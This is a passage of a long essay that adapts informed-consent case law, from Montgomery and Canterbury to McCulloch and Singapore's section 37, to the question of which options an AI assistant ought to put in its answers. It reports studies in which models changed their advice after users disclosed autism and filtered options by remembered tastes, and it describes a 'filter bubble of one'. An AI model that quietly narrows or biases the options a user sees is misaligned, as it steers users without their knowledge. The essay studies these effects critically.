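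The reversal is evidence that the standard can create more liability than a legislature will accept. It has little bearing on whether Jandre would have wanted to know about the ultrasound. The UK Supreme Court faced a similar complaint and accepted that its test would make lawsuits less predictable. It considered this tolerable because the test would protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. A developer who uses the test to design answers has less to lose from unpredictability, because no damages are at stake.

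### Are patients consumers?

The *Montgomery* judges observed that people now widely treat patients as "consumers exercising choices". Jackson (2021), in *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’*, gives reasons to be wary of this comparison. Patients are often ill and frightened, and their doctors must put their care first, whereas a retailer is trying to sell something. Jackson also points out that disclosure often fails consumers, who skip terms and conditions. Many assume a website with a privacy policy must protect their privacy, when the policy may permit wider use of their data. She suggests the comparison would be more useful as a reminder of how hard it is to communicate with patients.

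The judges had partly anticipated this. They said a doctor doesn't fulfill the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", and that a patient may decline to hear about the risks. They also based the duty on the patient's entitlement to decide, which holds whether or not choosing a treatment is like shopping. Jackson's evidence gives reason to doubt that people will use what they are told, but it doesn't undermine materiality as a way to choose what to tell them.

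Her objection applies more strongly to AI assistants, because their developers are selling a product. On the other hand, Jackson reports that doctors say they don't have time to tailor each consent conversation, whereas a conversation with an assistant mostly takes up the reader's time.

### When is an option material to a user?

Under this test, adapted to an assistant, an option is material if a reasonable person in the user's position would likely give it weight in deciding what to do or think. The user's position means what the user has said and what the assistant can reasonably infer from it.

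*Canterbury*'s two factors need some adjustment, because the court designed them for risks. The significance of an explanation depends on how likely it is to be true and how much harm would come from missing it. The significance of a course of action depends on how likely it is to serve the user better than the options already in the answer, and by how much. (Whether an alternative is reasonable at all is a separate matter, which *McCulloch* leaves to professional judgment.)

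Suppose someone writes that their kitchen light has started to flicker and asks which replacement bulb to buy. The old bulb is probably worn out, but there is a small chance, say one in fifty, that a wire in the fitting has come loose, which can cause overheating and start a fire. A reasonable person would want to know this, because it is a reason to turn the light off and call an electrician if a new bulb doesn't stop the flicker. There may also be an even chance that the fault is in the bulb's electronics rather than in the part that gives off light. This is twenty-five times as likely as a loose wire, but the answer can leave it out because the user would throw the bulb away whichever part had failed.

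The user in this example asked only about bulbs, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the loose wire. The Scottish courts would have required Montgomery to ask about specific risks before her doctor had to explain them. The UK Supreme Court called this a reversal of logic, because such a rule gives the least help to people who don't know what the risks are.

Under this test, the number of options depends on the question. The question about the light needs two explanations, while a question about changing careers might need six courses of action. *Canterbury*'s point about combined risks also applies to omitted options. A reasonable person might have only slight interest in each of five omitted options but still want to know that they exist, and the assistant can mention this in one sentence.

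### One default for a varied population

A developer has to decide how an assistant will respond to everyone who types roughly the same sentence, and those people may have little else in common.

Suppose a million people ask the same question, and a particular option matters to 2 percent of them. If the reasonable person is the typical one, the answer omits an option that matters to 20,000 people. Reading about it might take the other 980,000 people five seconds each, or about 1,360 hours altogether. That is about four minutes for each person who needs the option. The option is therefore worth including if it is worth more than four minutes to each of those 20,000 people, as almost anything with serious consequences would be.

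The calculation counts only reading time, so it would mislead a developer who used it to justify thirty extra lines. Many readers would stop before reaching the one that mattered to them. But the calculation shows why a default answer shouldn't be built around an average user. It is better to consider whether a reasonable person in any sizable group of users would take the option into account. The group can be smaller when the stakes are higher.

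The same applies to what users already know. *Canterbury* lets doctors skip dangers that people of average sophistication are aware of. But the D.C. Circuit also refused in that case to make patients ask for information, warning that a rule that presumes too much sophistication would be unfair to many of them. A teenager in a first apartment might need a warning about loose wires that an electrician wouldn't.

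### Measuring what people find significant

Courts largely have to guess what a reasonable person would want to know. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit left the question to jurors. The judges in *Montgomery* had slightly better evidence, because both McLellan and an expert witness for the health board predicted that most women would ask for a caesarean if they knew about the risk. A developer can test such predictions.

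A developer could use a survey to find out what a reasonable person would want to be told. Specialists would first list the possible options for a common question, with the likelihood and consequences of each. The developer would then describe the situation to several hundred people who resemble the assistant's users and ask which options they would want to hear about. Respondents would not know how things turned out, so hindsight could not distort their answers. The survey should limit how many options each person can choose, perhaps to four out of twelve, because without a limit people would have no reason to leave any out.

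A developer could also run an experiment in which only half the users see the option in their answer. If the two groups make different decisions, the option probably matters, although persuasive wording could have the same effect. If they make the same decisions, the result is harder to interpret. Users may have considered the option and rejected it, in which case it could still be material under *Canterbury*. Or they may not have read about it, just as Jackson's consumers skip the terms and conditions.

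Both methods produce percentages, but the developer still has to choose a cutoff. A simple majority would exclude the pig gelatin. It would help to report results separately for different groups and to set a lower cutoff for options with grave consequences. For example, a 1 in 14,000 risk to the other eye might rank near the bottom in a survey of eye patients, but it would probably rank near the top among patients with only one good eye. An assistant could use that second result only if it knew that the user had only one good eye.

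## Should the range be fitted to the person asking?

The subjective standard judges disclosure by what the particular patient would consider important, however unusual the patient's reasons. It goes further than *Montgomery*'s second limb because the doctor would be responsible even for concerns he could not have discovered.

The ethical case for fitting the range to the person is that people value different things and the choice belongs to them. One patient with advanced cancer wants to live as long as possible. Another mainly wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding in June, so she needs to know which side effects come in the first few weeks. The D.C. Circuit itself said in *Canterbury* that a patient is "free to decide for any reason that appeals to him". If that is right, it seems odd to let the interests of an imaginary reasonable person determine what the patient is told.

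### Disclosure and causation

A patient has to prove, among other things, that the doctor should have said more (disclosure) and that hearing it would have changed the decision (causation). The two are easily confused, but a court can judge each by the standard of a reasonable person or of the actual patient, and it need not use the same standard for both.

*Canterbury* applies an objective test to both disclosure and causation. On causation, the jury considers what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if properly informed. The patient may testify, but the testimony is not decisive. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the patient is answering a hypothetical question after suffering the undisclosed harm. It considered the answer little better than a guess, and thought relying on it would expose the doctor to "the patient's hindsight and bitterness".

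The leading case on the other side is the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *Scott v. Bradford* (1979). Norma Jo Scott had fibroid tumors in her uterus and signed a routine consent form before a hysterectomy. Afterwards urine leaked from her bladder into her vagina through an abnormal opening, and she needed three more operations to correct this. She said the surgeon had not told her about the risks or the alternatives, and that she would have refused the operation if he had.

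The court made causation subjective. The jury must decide whether the patient who is suing would have refused, which requires judging whether she is telling the truth. Under *Canterbury*'s rule, a patient who would have refused recovers nothing if a reasonable person would have agreed. The Oklahoma judges thought that rule destroyed the right disclosure is supposed to protect.

The opinion is less clear about disclosure. The court measured the duty by the patient's need to know and added that a risk is material if it "would be likely to affect patient's decision". "Patient" here could mean the particular patient or patients in general. Scott had asked for a jury instruction that used *Canterbury*'s reasonable-person definition. The court cited *Canterbury* on the point but did not adopt that wording.

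The same court repeated the sentence in *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017) but added "the" before "patient's decision", which slightly favors the reading based on the individual patient. Dana Hurley's gynecologist had let an assistant who was not a doctor do much of the cutting on one side of a hysterectomy, and Hurley's ureter was perforated. The justices agreed unanimously that doctors must tell patients who will perform significant parts of an operation. But most patients would want to know that, so the case did not test the difference between the two readings.

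*Scott*'s test is therefore clearly subjective for causation but only arguably so for disclosure. Four of the nine justices preferred *Canterbury*'s test, and Scott herself lost because the majority thought the trial judge's instructions had been adequate.

The majority answered the worry about hindsight by arguing that a careful doctor can protect himself by informing every patient adequately, so that the question of causation never comes up. This works only if the doctor can tell in advance what counts as adequate. If the standard for disclosure were also fully subjective, a doctor could cover everything a reasonable patient might want to know and still be liable for missing a concern he had never heard of.

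The ruling that made *Scott* famous concerns causation, which matters when a court is deciding whether to award damages. It has little direct use for someone designing an assistant's answers, who has to decide only what to disclose. The reasoning behind it is more useful. If people are entitled to make choices that most others would not, an assistant shouldn't leave out an option merely because most users would turn it down.

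### Singapore tries a patient-centered rule

Hii Chii Kok had a lung tumor, and a scan showed two suspicious spots on his pancreas. His doctors told him the spots were probably tumors too, but might be hyperplasia, an overgrowth of cells. They suggested either surgery or another scan in six months. He chose surgery, and the spots turned out not to be the suspected tumors. He lost his lawsuit, but the Singapore Court of Appeal (2017) used the case to stop applying *Bolam* to medical advice.

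It replaced *Bolam* with a three-stage test. The patient must first show that the missing information was material, either to a reasonable patient in the same position or to this patient for reasons the doctor knew or had reason to believe. The court then checks whether the doctor had the information. If so, the doctor must justify withholding it, and the court decides whether the justification is sound.

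The reasonable patient in this test can be quite specific. A very slight risk of scarring from facial surgery may not matter to most people, but it would matter to most reasonable people who hoped to become models. The second limb is needed only for concerns that even a reasonable person in the patient's position would not share, and the court protected doctors there by holding that they have no open-ended duty to draw out such concerns. The judges quoted a legal scholar's example of a keen amateur footballer who would care about a small loss of movement in the knee. The doctor cannot know this unless the patient mentions it.

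Singapore's parliament soon replaced the test. According to *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, an overview by the law firm Kennedys, the government set up a workgroup after several prominent disciplinary cases. In one, Dr. Lim Lian Arn was fined $100,000 for not explaining the risks of a fairly routine steroid injection. A higher court overturned the conviction and said that doctors need not mention every conceivable risk. The workgroup found that doctors were unsure what the law required, and some admitted to practicing defensively.

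Section 37 of the *Civil Law Act 1909*, in force since July 2022, makes the profession's opinion part of the test again. A doctor meets the standard if a respectable body of medical opinion accepts what he did and that opinion is logical. But he can rely on that opinion only if it requires him to tell the patient what a person in the same circumstances would reasonably need to know and what is material to this patient, even for an idiosyncratic reason. The second requirement covers only concerns that the patient raised or that are apparent from medical records the doctor ought to have reviewed.

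The statute illustrates the part about records with a patient considering a knee replacement. The operation occasionally leaves slightly dry skin, which hardly anyone would want to hear about. This patient dreads it but doesn't tell her new doctor. A year earlier, she repeatedly asked another doctor at the same hospital about it. His notes are in her file, so her new doctor has to tell her about the risk.

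So Singapore changed who judges the doctor much more than what the patient should hear. The Ministry of Health says in *Amendments to Medical Registration Act and Civil Law Act* (2020) that the new test is neither doctor-centric nor patient-centric. Tan and Gunasekaran report in *Understanding Section 37’s Impact on the Duty to Advise* that Justice Judith Prakash has suggested the test is perhaps a hybrid and does not fully restore *Bolam*. No court had interpreted the test when she spoke, two years after it took effect.

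The episode is good evidence that doctors found a patient-centered rule hard to work with, but weaker evidence against the rule itself. The steroid case was a disciplinary matter, and the courts corrected it without any new statute. Even after the retreat, lawmakers kept the patient's own concerns in the rule but limited them to those a doctor could find out about.

### Can an assistant simply ask?

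The D.C. Circuit objected to a subjective rule, in effect, because doctors can't know what a patient is thinking. An assistant seems better placed than a doctor to overcome this objection, because it can ask questions without keeping other people waiting and may have a record of earlier conversations.

So far, assistants rarely ask for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analyzed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11 percent of those cases. The models ranged from 8 billion to over 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones did not clearly do better.

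The models often seem able to tell that something is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they could recognize an ambiguous question, such as "Who was the president?" with no year given, when asked to judge it. When asked to answer such a question, they seldom checked what the user meant. They asked even less often when the prompt included retrieved background material, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Remembered facts about a user might have the same effect. If so, an assistant with a long memory would ask fewer questions while having more material on which to base a wrong guess.

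Developers can train models to ask more questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turned ordinary test questions into conversations in which the model receives the missing details only if it requests them. Training on such conversations improved the model's questions and its final answers. But each test conversation came with a checklist of what was missing, and a checklist would include the footballer's knee only if somebody had already thought of it.

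Questions also take up the user's time. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies of health assistants that seek context. One early version asked questions for at least four turns before it offered any possible conditions. Another listed matching conditions immediately and then asked its questions. All the later versions also answered immediately.

When an assistant is unsure what the user values, it has good reason to answer before asking. Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. "Would you consider mediation?" takes about as long to read as "You could also try mediation," and the second needs no reply. The tenant may also have no opinion about mediation until someone explains what it is. It makes more sense to ask about facts that change which options exist, such as the country the tenant lives in or whether the lease has ended.

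The mind-reading objection therefore applies only partly to an assistant, which can easily find out facts and the preferences people already know they have. But people can't tell it how they feel about options they have never heard of. Maree Whitaker, for example, questioned her surgeon incessantly but didn't ask about the complication that could blind her.

The objection about later testimony also becomes weaker. The Singapore judges, who heard that patients often misremember what their doctors told them, recommended better records. A saved conversation shows exactly what an assistant disclosed, though not what the user would have done if it had mentioned an option it left out.

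### What personal information does to advice

An assistant's memory can work like the file in the knee case. If a user mentioned months ago that she can't stand dry skin, the assistant can include a side effect that it would otherwise leave out.

Memory can also make an answer worse. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The assistant retrieves the user's stored preference for music with a strong rhythm, because both relate to music, and recommends fast tracks. Over-personalization was widespread on the paper's benchmark, which was built around such cases.

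The fullest evidence on advice comes from *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), which tested how telling a model that you are autistic affects its advice. The researchers took 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day or politely decline. Six models then produced variations on these dilemmas and gave advice on them, with and without a sentence disclosing autism, for a total of 345,000 responses.

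Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest changes concerned social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining invitations 74.4 percent of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5 percent otherwise. Across all six models, disclosure made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. After disclosure, most of the models also more often advised users to stay home from a date, stick with a familiar choice or avoid a confrontation.

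Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution and did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". All but one said they would probably still disclose their autism when asking for this kind of advice.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also measured which of two options a model recommended when the user had already named both, not which options it would list in response to an open question. But a model that so strongly favors staying home might well not suggest going out to someone who asks how to spend Friday evening.

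That user would have trouble noticing, because ordinary users see one answer with plausible reasons and have nothing to compare it with. Several participants assumed the models were being condescending when they saw charts comparing the advice with and without disclosure. After reading a model's explanation for its advice, some judged it more kindly.

### Should personalization change what is included?

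Suppose a woman who once told her assistant that she hates hospitals now asks it what can be done about a badly worn knee. If the assistant fits its list to her tastes, it suggests exercise, weight loss and painkillers, and leaves out a knee replacement. She picks exercise, and the assistant records her choice as another sign that she prefers to avoid surgery. Joshi (2024) warned in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* that assistants built to please could enclose each user in a "filter bubble of one".

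The subjective standard doesn't support this kind of filtering, because a patient can find an option significant even if she wouldn't like or choose it. Someone who hates hospitals may still find it very significant that a few days in one could let her walk without pain. Her dislike is a reason to tell her how long the stay would be.

One possible rule would let personal information change the order of the options and the detail given about each, but not which options appear. Developers can at least write similar instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a setting in which the model may tailor its framing and examples to the user "even if the core answer is the same for everyone".

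The rule is too strict about both removing and adding options. A list of antibiotics for someone with a severe penicillin allergy should not offer penicillin. An allergy, a legal deadline or a fixed budget can make an option unavailable or unsuitable, whereas a diagnosis of autism or a dislike of hospitals usually can't. *Montgomery*, the Singapore court and section 37 all use the patient's own concerns to add to what a reasonable person would be told, and an assistant can do the same.

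An assistant can also hide an option by placing it late in the answer or saying little about it. If half a line on knee replacement follows eight paragraphs on exercise, many readers won't reach it. The assistant should therefore devote at least a sentence near the start of its answer to each option that a reasonable person would want to know about, giving its main advantage and drawback. It can then use personal information to decide which options to explain at length.

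A developer can check this by adapting Wohn and colleagues' method and asking the assistant the same open question many times, with and without a personal detail such as the dislike of hospitals. If the assistant usually mentions knee replacement without the detail and usually omits it with the detail, it is filtering by taste. It should still omit penicillin when the user mentions an allergy to it.

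## Which alternatives must be mentioned?

Most consent cases are about a risk of the treatment the patient received, and few are about a different treatment the doctor never mentioned. Courts routinely say that doctors must disclose alternatives too, but Hall calls this the least developed part of the duty. In *Duffy v. Flagg* (2006), for example, the Connecticut Supreme Court repeated the list in *Logan v. Greenwich Hospital Association* (1983) of what a doctor must disclose: the nature of the procedure, its risks, the alternatives and the expected benefits. *Logan* limited the alternatives to "feasible" and "viable" ones, and courts in other states have written "acceptable" or "available". These words don't specify who decides whether an alternative is good enough to mention.

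An alternative is possible if it exists and has some support, and reasonable if someone competent to judge also considers it suitable for the case. *Montgomery* required UK doctors to disclose reasonable alternatives but did not make clear who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question eight years later.

### McCulloch v Forth Valley

Neil McCulloch, aged 39, arrived at a Scottish hospital in March 2012 with severe chest pain and vomiting. Tests suggested pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart, and showed fluid in the sac. He became so ill that doctors put him on a ventilator, but a week after arriving he was well enough to go home with antibiotics. Two days later an ambulance brought him back with the same pain.

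The hospital's doctors asked a cardiologist, Dr. Labinjoh, to help interpret an ultrasound scan of the patient's heart. The scan didn't worry her, but she went to see him anyway, and he told her he had no chest pain. She didn't prescribe or mention a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) such as ibuprofen, because he wasn't in pain and nobody had clearly diagnosed pericarditis. He went home on April 6 and died the next day. His heart had stopped because the fluid around it was squeezing it too tightly for it to fill properly.

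His widow and other relatives sued the health board. They said that Labinjoh should have told him about NSAIDs, that he would have taken one, and that it would have saved his life.

The expert witnesses agreed that doctors normally prescribe NSAIDs for pericarditis, but they disagreed about patients without pain. The family's expert, Dr. Flapan, said doctors usually prescribe the drugs anyway, because reducing the inflammation also reduces the fluid. The board's expert, Dr. Bloomfield, saw no benefit without pain, and McCulloch's history of stomach trouble was a reason to avoid them. No clinical trial had settled the question. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical.

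In the Supreme Court, the family's lawyer accepted that the profession decides which alternatives a doctor ought to know about. But he argued that the court should decide whether an alternative is reasonable, because that depends on the patient's circumstances, aims and values. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows (2023) called this argument "beguiling but flawed" and held, for a unanimous court, that the *Bolam* test determines whether an alternative is reasonable. Bloomfield's evidence showed that a responsible body of medical opinion supported Labinjoh's view, so she had no duty to mention NSAIDs.

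### Filter, then disclose

The judges explained their rule with an invented case in which a doctor diagnoses a condition that has ten possible treatments. Using her clinical judgment, and with the support of responsible medical opinion, she decides that only four are reasonable for this patient. She must tell the patient about all four, including the three she isn't recommending, and explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each. If having no treatment is also reasonable, she must mention that too. She doesn't have to mention the other six treatments.

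The doctor therefore first uses professional judgment to narrow the possible alternatives to the reasonable ones, and must then disclose all of those. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows stressed that a doctor can't use this judgment to present only the treatments she prefers. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, raised the idea of letting doctors shorten the list further for patients who seem uninterested. The judges rejected it because doctors would then be unsure which reasonable treatments they could leave out. A patient may ask to hear less, but a doctor shouldn't leave out reasonable treatments on her own initiative.

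The judges also said that Labinjoh would have had no duty to tell McCulloch about NSAIDs even if she had known that a responsible body of cardiologists would have given them to a patient like him, as long as other responsible cardiologists shared her view. A second doctor could therefore keep a different four of the ten treatments. Two patients with the same illness could hear lists with nothing in common, and both doctors would have met the legal standard.

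UK law treats risks differently from alternatives. The profession decides which risks a doctor should know about, but the court decides which of them are material. With alternatives, the profession also decides which are worth mentioning. A patient may therefore be entitled to hear about a one percent risk that most doctors wouldn't mention, but not about a treatment that half of doctors would offer.

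### Was the court right?

Several of the court's reasons concern consistency with earlier decisions and with the views of medical bodies. The others are practical.

One of the judges' reasons is that doctors would face a conflict if they had to tell patients about treatments they considered unsuitable. The judges borrowed an example from an earlier Scottish case, of a common treatment that is dangerous for a particular patient because of the drugs he takes for something else. Heywood and Miola (2025) reply in *Back to the future* that a doctor could explain this to the patient quickly. The facts of *McCulloch* support them. Labinjoh did talk to McCulloch about draining the fluid with a needle, which he had heard about during his first stay, and advised him against it because she didn't think it was a reasonable option.

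Another reason is that too much information can confuse patients. The British Medical Association warned against "bombarding" them with "every possible potential treatment for every potential diagnosis", whether mainstream or fringe. This is a good argument against telling patients everything, but a weaker one against telling McCulloch about NSAIDs, a familiar type of drug that leading textbooks recommended for his suspected condition.

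The judges also feared that leaving the question to courts would push doctors into defensive medicine, for example by listing every treatment they could think of. This is a serious problem for someone who may have to pay damages.

Heywood and Miola's main objection is that the court merged two separate tasks. Identifying treatments that might help takes medical skill, but deciding whether to tell the patient about them doesn't. They cite a passage in *Montgomery* saying that a doctor's expertise doesn't make discussing "the availability of an alternative form of treatment" purely a matter of professional judgment. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows quoted the same passage, but in their reading the duty to discuss alternatives begins only after the doctor has decided which ones are reasonable. The wording of *Montgomery* allows this reading, though it greatly reduces the passage's benefit to patients.

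Other academics are divided. Stanley and Forsberg (2024), in *Disappointingly clinical*, consider the split between risks and alternatives artificial, but explore ways to reconcile the two decisions. Austin (2024), in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board [2023] UKSC 26*, disputes the court's claim to be consistent with *Montgomery* and fears that the ruling will also weaken patients' protection over the disclosure of risks. Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, thinks the decision defensible, but criticizes the judges for ignoring Singapore's Court of Appeal. That court had interpreted *Montgomery* to mean that disclosure of both risks and alternatives depends on what the patient would want to know. Tan also quotes Amirthalingam, who supports the professional test and argues that respecting a patient's autonomy "does not equate with freedom of choice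 for the patient".

McCulloch's family claimed that Labinjoh should have told him about the option of an NSAID, which would have let him ask another doctor. Amirthalingam is right that a patient can't demand any treatment he likes, but that doesn't answer the family's claim, because they didn't argue that Labinjoh had to prescribe the drug against her judgment.

### Options the doctor does not recommend

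Two American courts have taken a broader view of what doctors must tell patients. Jean Matthies was 81 and living alone in New Jersey when she fell and broke her hip in 1990. An orthopedic surgeon, Edward Mastromonaco, decided not to pin the hip with screws because she was frail, he thought her bones were too porous to hold them, and an old stroke had already limited the use of that leg. He prescribed bed rest instead, which he knew was controversial. The broken bone soon moved out of place, and she never walked again.

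Mastromonaco said he had discussed surgery with Matthies and that she had refused it. Her daughter testified that he had called the fracture "just a little crack" and had never discussed the alternatives with her. A jury decided that choosing bed rest was not malpractice, but the trial judge had not let it consider whether Matthies had given informed consent.

In *Matthies v. Mastromonaco* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial on both questions. Justice Pollock wrote that a doctor must disclose the medically reasonable alternatives he doesn't recommend, because otherwise he "effectively makes the choice for the patient". The duty matters most when choosing one treatment rules out another or makes it much riskier. New Jersey's model jury instructions now include this duty.

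Teresa Allen swallowed a small nail in Oklahoma in 2009. An X-ray showed it in her stomach. The emergency doctor, John Harrison, sent her home to eat fiber and let the nail pass. He did not tell her that a specialist might be able to remove it with surgery or an endoscope, a flexible tube passed down the throat. The next day she began vomiting severely and went to another hospital, where surgeons removed the nail and treated her for a perforated bowel. She later needed two more operations.

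In *Allen v. Harrison*, the doctor argued that he had no duty to mention procedures he wasn't qualified to perform. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Colbert (2016) wrote that a doctor must disclose medically reasonable alternatives even when he doesn't prefer them or can't provide them, and that he may need to consult a colleague to do so.

These decisions are closer to *McCulloch* than they first appear, since all three courts require doctors to disclose every reasonable alternative. Harrison had acknowledged that removing the nail was medically reasonable, so he would probably have had to mention it under the UK rule too. Heywood and Miola fear, however, that *McCulloch* could excuse a doctor who omits a suitable treatment because her hospital lacks the money or equipment for it. The judgment uses "reasonable" to mean clinically suitable, which suggests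 that it would not excuse her. But Tan notes that UK law has not settled whether doctors must mention treatments that are available only privately or abroad.

*Matthies* would be harder for a UK court. The surgeon's expert agreed that the screws probably wouldn't hold, so *Bolam* might have protected a decision to rule surgery out. But Mastromonaco also testified that Matthies "wanted to live alone, but she couldn't live alone", and that he wanted her to have professional care. That was a judgment about how she should live. Pollock wrote that doctors may not impose their values on patients or replace a patient's attitude to risk with their own. Similarly, the Scottish appeal judges in *McCulloch* did not extend their rule to a doctor who rejects a treatment by taking a decision "more properly left to the patient". On either view, a doctor could properly rule out surgery because the patient's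 bones were porous, but not because he preferred that she live in a nursing home.

The two cases are also unusual because the option left out for both women, surgery, was more aggressive than the treatment the doctor recommended. Hall reports that American courts usually enforce the duty to disclose alternatives when the doctor left out something less invasive. Most courts treat a dispute over a more aggressive option as ordinary malpractice.

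### The "mini-course in medical science"

*Vandi v. Permanente Medical Group* shows why many courts are cautious. Daniel Vandi, a nurse anesthetist, had a seizure in an operating room on a Saturday in 1987. An emergency doctor consulted a neurologist, who advised medication and an MRI scan the following Monday. The hospital could have done a CT scan that day, but nobody told him. He turned out to have two brain abscesses, which left him partly paralyzed.

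The jury found that the doctors had not been negligent in waiting. Vandi argued on appeal that they should at least have told him about the CT scan. Judge Sparks (1992), in *Vandi v. Permanente Medical Group, Inc*, replied that if competent doctors would have recommended the scan, failing to recommend it was already negligence. A separate duty to mention it would matter only when competent practice didn't call for the scan. Dozens or even hundreds of tests might fit that description, and each could look important in hindsight. An earlier California court had said that patients don't need a "mini-course in medical science", and Sparks thought Vandi's proposed rule would lead to one.

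But Vandi wanted to know about one test, which was available two days sooner than the one his doctors had planned. A court could require doctors to mention that test without requiring them to mention hundreds of others. The lead opinion in *Jandre*, the Wisconsin case about the missed ultrasound, similarly required doctors to disclose one better test but not to discuss every rare disease.

Sparks left an exception for cases in which competent doctors would mention a procedure even though they didn't recommend it. He discussed an earlier case, *Jamison v. Lindsay*, in which a pathologist found immature tissue in a growth and reported the growth as benign. The pathologist knew that many others in his field regarded such tissue as a possible sign of cancer, but he didn't tell the surgeon. The appeal court suggested that a jury could have considered whether he had a duty to disclose that view.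 Under *McCulloch*, by contrast, a doctor may keep quiet about a respectable view that she doesn't share.

### How much detail?

*McCulloch* requires a doctor to explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of every reasonable alternative. According to Hall, the American Law Institute's Restatement instead requires doctors to disclose only the existence and basic nature of "material" alternatives. The patient can then ask for more information.

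In states that use the professional standard, an alternative is material if other doctors think a competent colleague should discuss it. In states that use the reasonable-patient standard, the Restatement suggests leaving out alternatives that the doctor reasonably believes are medically unreasonable, unless the patient has shown an interest in them. This is close to the filter in *McCulloch*, except that a patient can bring an option back by showing an interest in it. Hall admits that the approach is fairly novel and that no developed case law supports it.

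One reason for the limit is that doctors may not work from a list of alternatives. Hall quotes Lidz and Meisel, who wrote for a presidential commission in 1982 that a doctor typically settles on a diagnosis and a preferred treatment early, often without consciously comparing alternatives. Hall also cites Gilboa and Pelled, who argue that having to choose among many treatments can burden patients. A doctor required to explain every alternative in detail would often have to work out the list for the first time and then tell patients more than they wanted to know.

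Oregon initially requires even less of doctors. Under a 1977 statute, a doctor must describe the treatment in general terms, say that there may be alternatives and that there are risks, and then ask whether the patient wants a more detailed explanation. If the patient does, the doctor must explain the procedure, the viable alternatives and the material risks "in substantial detail", unless this would harm the patient. The statute was a compromise between the state's medical association and its trial lawyers.

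In *Zacher v. Petty* (1992), Justice Peterson explained that a general statement that alternatives exist is enough if the doctor also asks whether the patient wants to know more and the patient says no. A doctor who doesn't ask must give the full explanation. In that case, a surgeon had removed Carroll Zacher's uterus, ovaries and fallopian tubes, and there was evidence that he had never asked her this. Three doctors testified that he should have told her about nonsurgical treatments. The Oregon Supreme Court restored the jury's verdict for Zacher.

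Patients learn so little from Oregon's first step that they may not know whether to ask for more. "There are other treatments" could mean another brand of the same pill or a way to avoid surgery. Two-step disclosure works better when the first step names the options, as the Restatement requires, and the second includes Oregon's question about whether the patient wants more detail. A patient who hears "hormone treatment" can tell that it might let her avoid surgery and decide whether to ask about it.

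### Applying the two stages to an assistant

The filter-then-disclose rule can be adapted to many questions outside medicine. Suppose a freelance illustrator asks an AI assistant how to get a client to pay an overdue invoice for $900. She has sent three reminders and phoned twice, and the client refuses to discuss it. There are at least ten possible alternatives:

| Possible alternative | Keep it? | Reason |
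|---|---|---|
| Send another reminder | No | Three have failed |
| Phone again | No | The client refuses to talk |
| Propose mediation | No | The client refuses to talk |
| Refuse to do more work | No | No more work is planned |
| Hire a lawyer for a full lawsuit | No | It would probably cost more than $900 |
| Accuse the client publicly | No | It could lead to a legal dispute |
| Offer installments in writing | Yes | The client may be short of cash |
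| Charge interest | Yes | It adds pressure, if the contract or local law allows it |
| Go to small claims court | Yes | It is designed for debts of this size |
| Use a collection agency | Yes | It saves her time in return for a share of the money |

Even if the assistant thinks small claims court is the best choice, it should still name the other three options. It should also mention giving up on the debt, since $900 may not be worth the trouble to her.

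The entry on interest shows how an assistant's filter should differ from a doctor's. A doctor can examine the patient before ruling a treatment out, but the assistant hasn't seen the contract. When a missing fact determines whether an option is suitable, the assistant can keep the option and state the condition. It should remove an option only for reasons that apply to this user, such as cost, danger or having already tried it.

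The court's practical reasons for a generous filter apply less well to an assistant. An assistant that gives advice isn't offering to carry out the option, so it can easily name one and advise against it. Developers can also write their rule in advance rather than wait for a judge. The concern about bombarding people still applies, because ten options on a screen can confuse a reader as much as a long speech from a doctor. An assistant can avoid most of this problem by naming each option in one line and offering to say more about any of them.

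### Should the range depend on which assistant someone asks?

Under *McCulloch*, a doctor may leave out a treatment that she knows other responsible doctors would offer. The same rule for AI would allow two assistants to answer the same question with different lists of options, as long as competent specialists supported each list.

Doctors' disagreement about which treatments are reasonable gives patients some protection. Suppose 60 percent of specialists consider a treatment unreasonable, 40 percent would offer it, and each mentions only what he would offer. A patient who sees one specialist at random has a 40 percent chance of hearing about the treatment. A patient who sees two has a 64 percent chance, because the chance that both leave it out is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent.

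An assistant that adopted the majority's view could end up never mentioning the treatment. If a million people with the condition asked it, none would hear about an option that 400,000 would have heard about from a specialist. Another assistant trained on similar material might leave it out too. Users would have no way to tell that specialists disagreed.

That isn't acceptable as a general policy for a system used by millions, especially when it is so easy to correct. When competent specialists disagree about whether an option is reasonable, the assistant should name the option and describe the disagreement. For a patient like McCulloch, it could say that some cardiologists would prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug to reduce the fluid, while others see no benefit unless the patient is in pain.

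People can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so a user who reads about it might take it without seeing a doctor. The assistant should therefore include the main reason against the drug, which for McCulloch was his stomach trouble, and tell the user to check with their doctors. Describing a disagreement can also make a weak minority view look stronger than it is. To reduce this risk, the assistant can say roughly how specialists divide, if it knows, and leave out views that no competent doctor supports.

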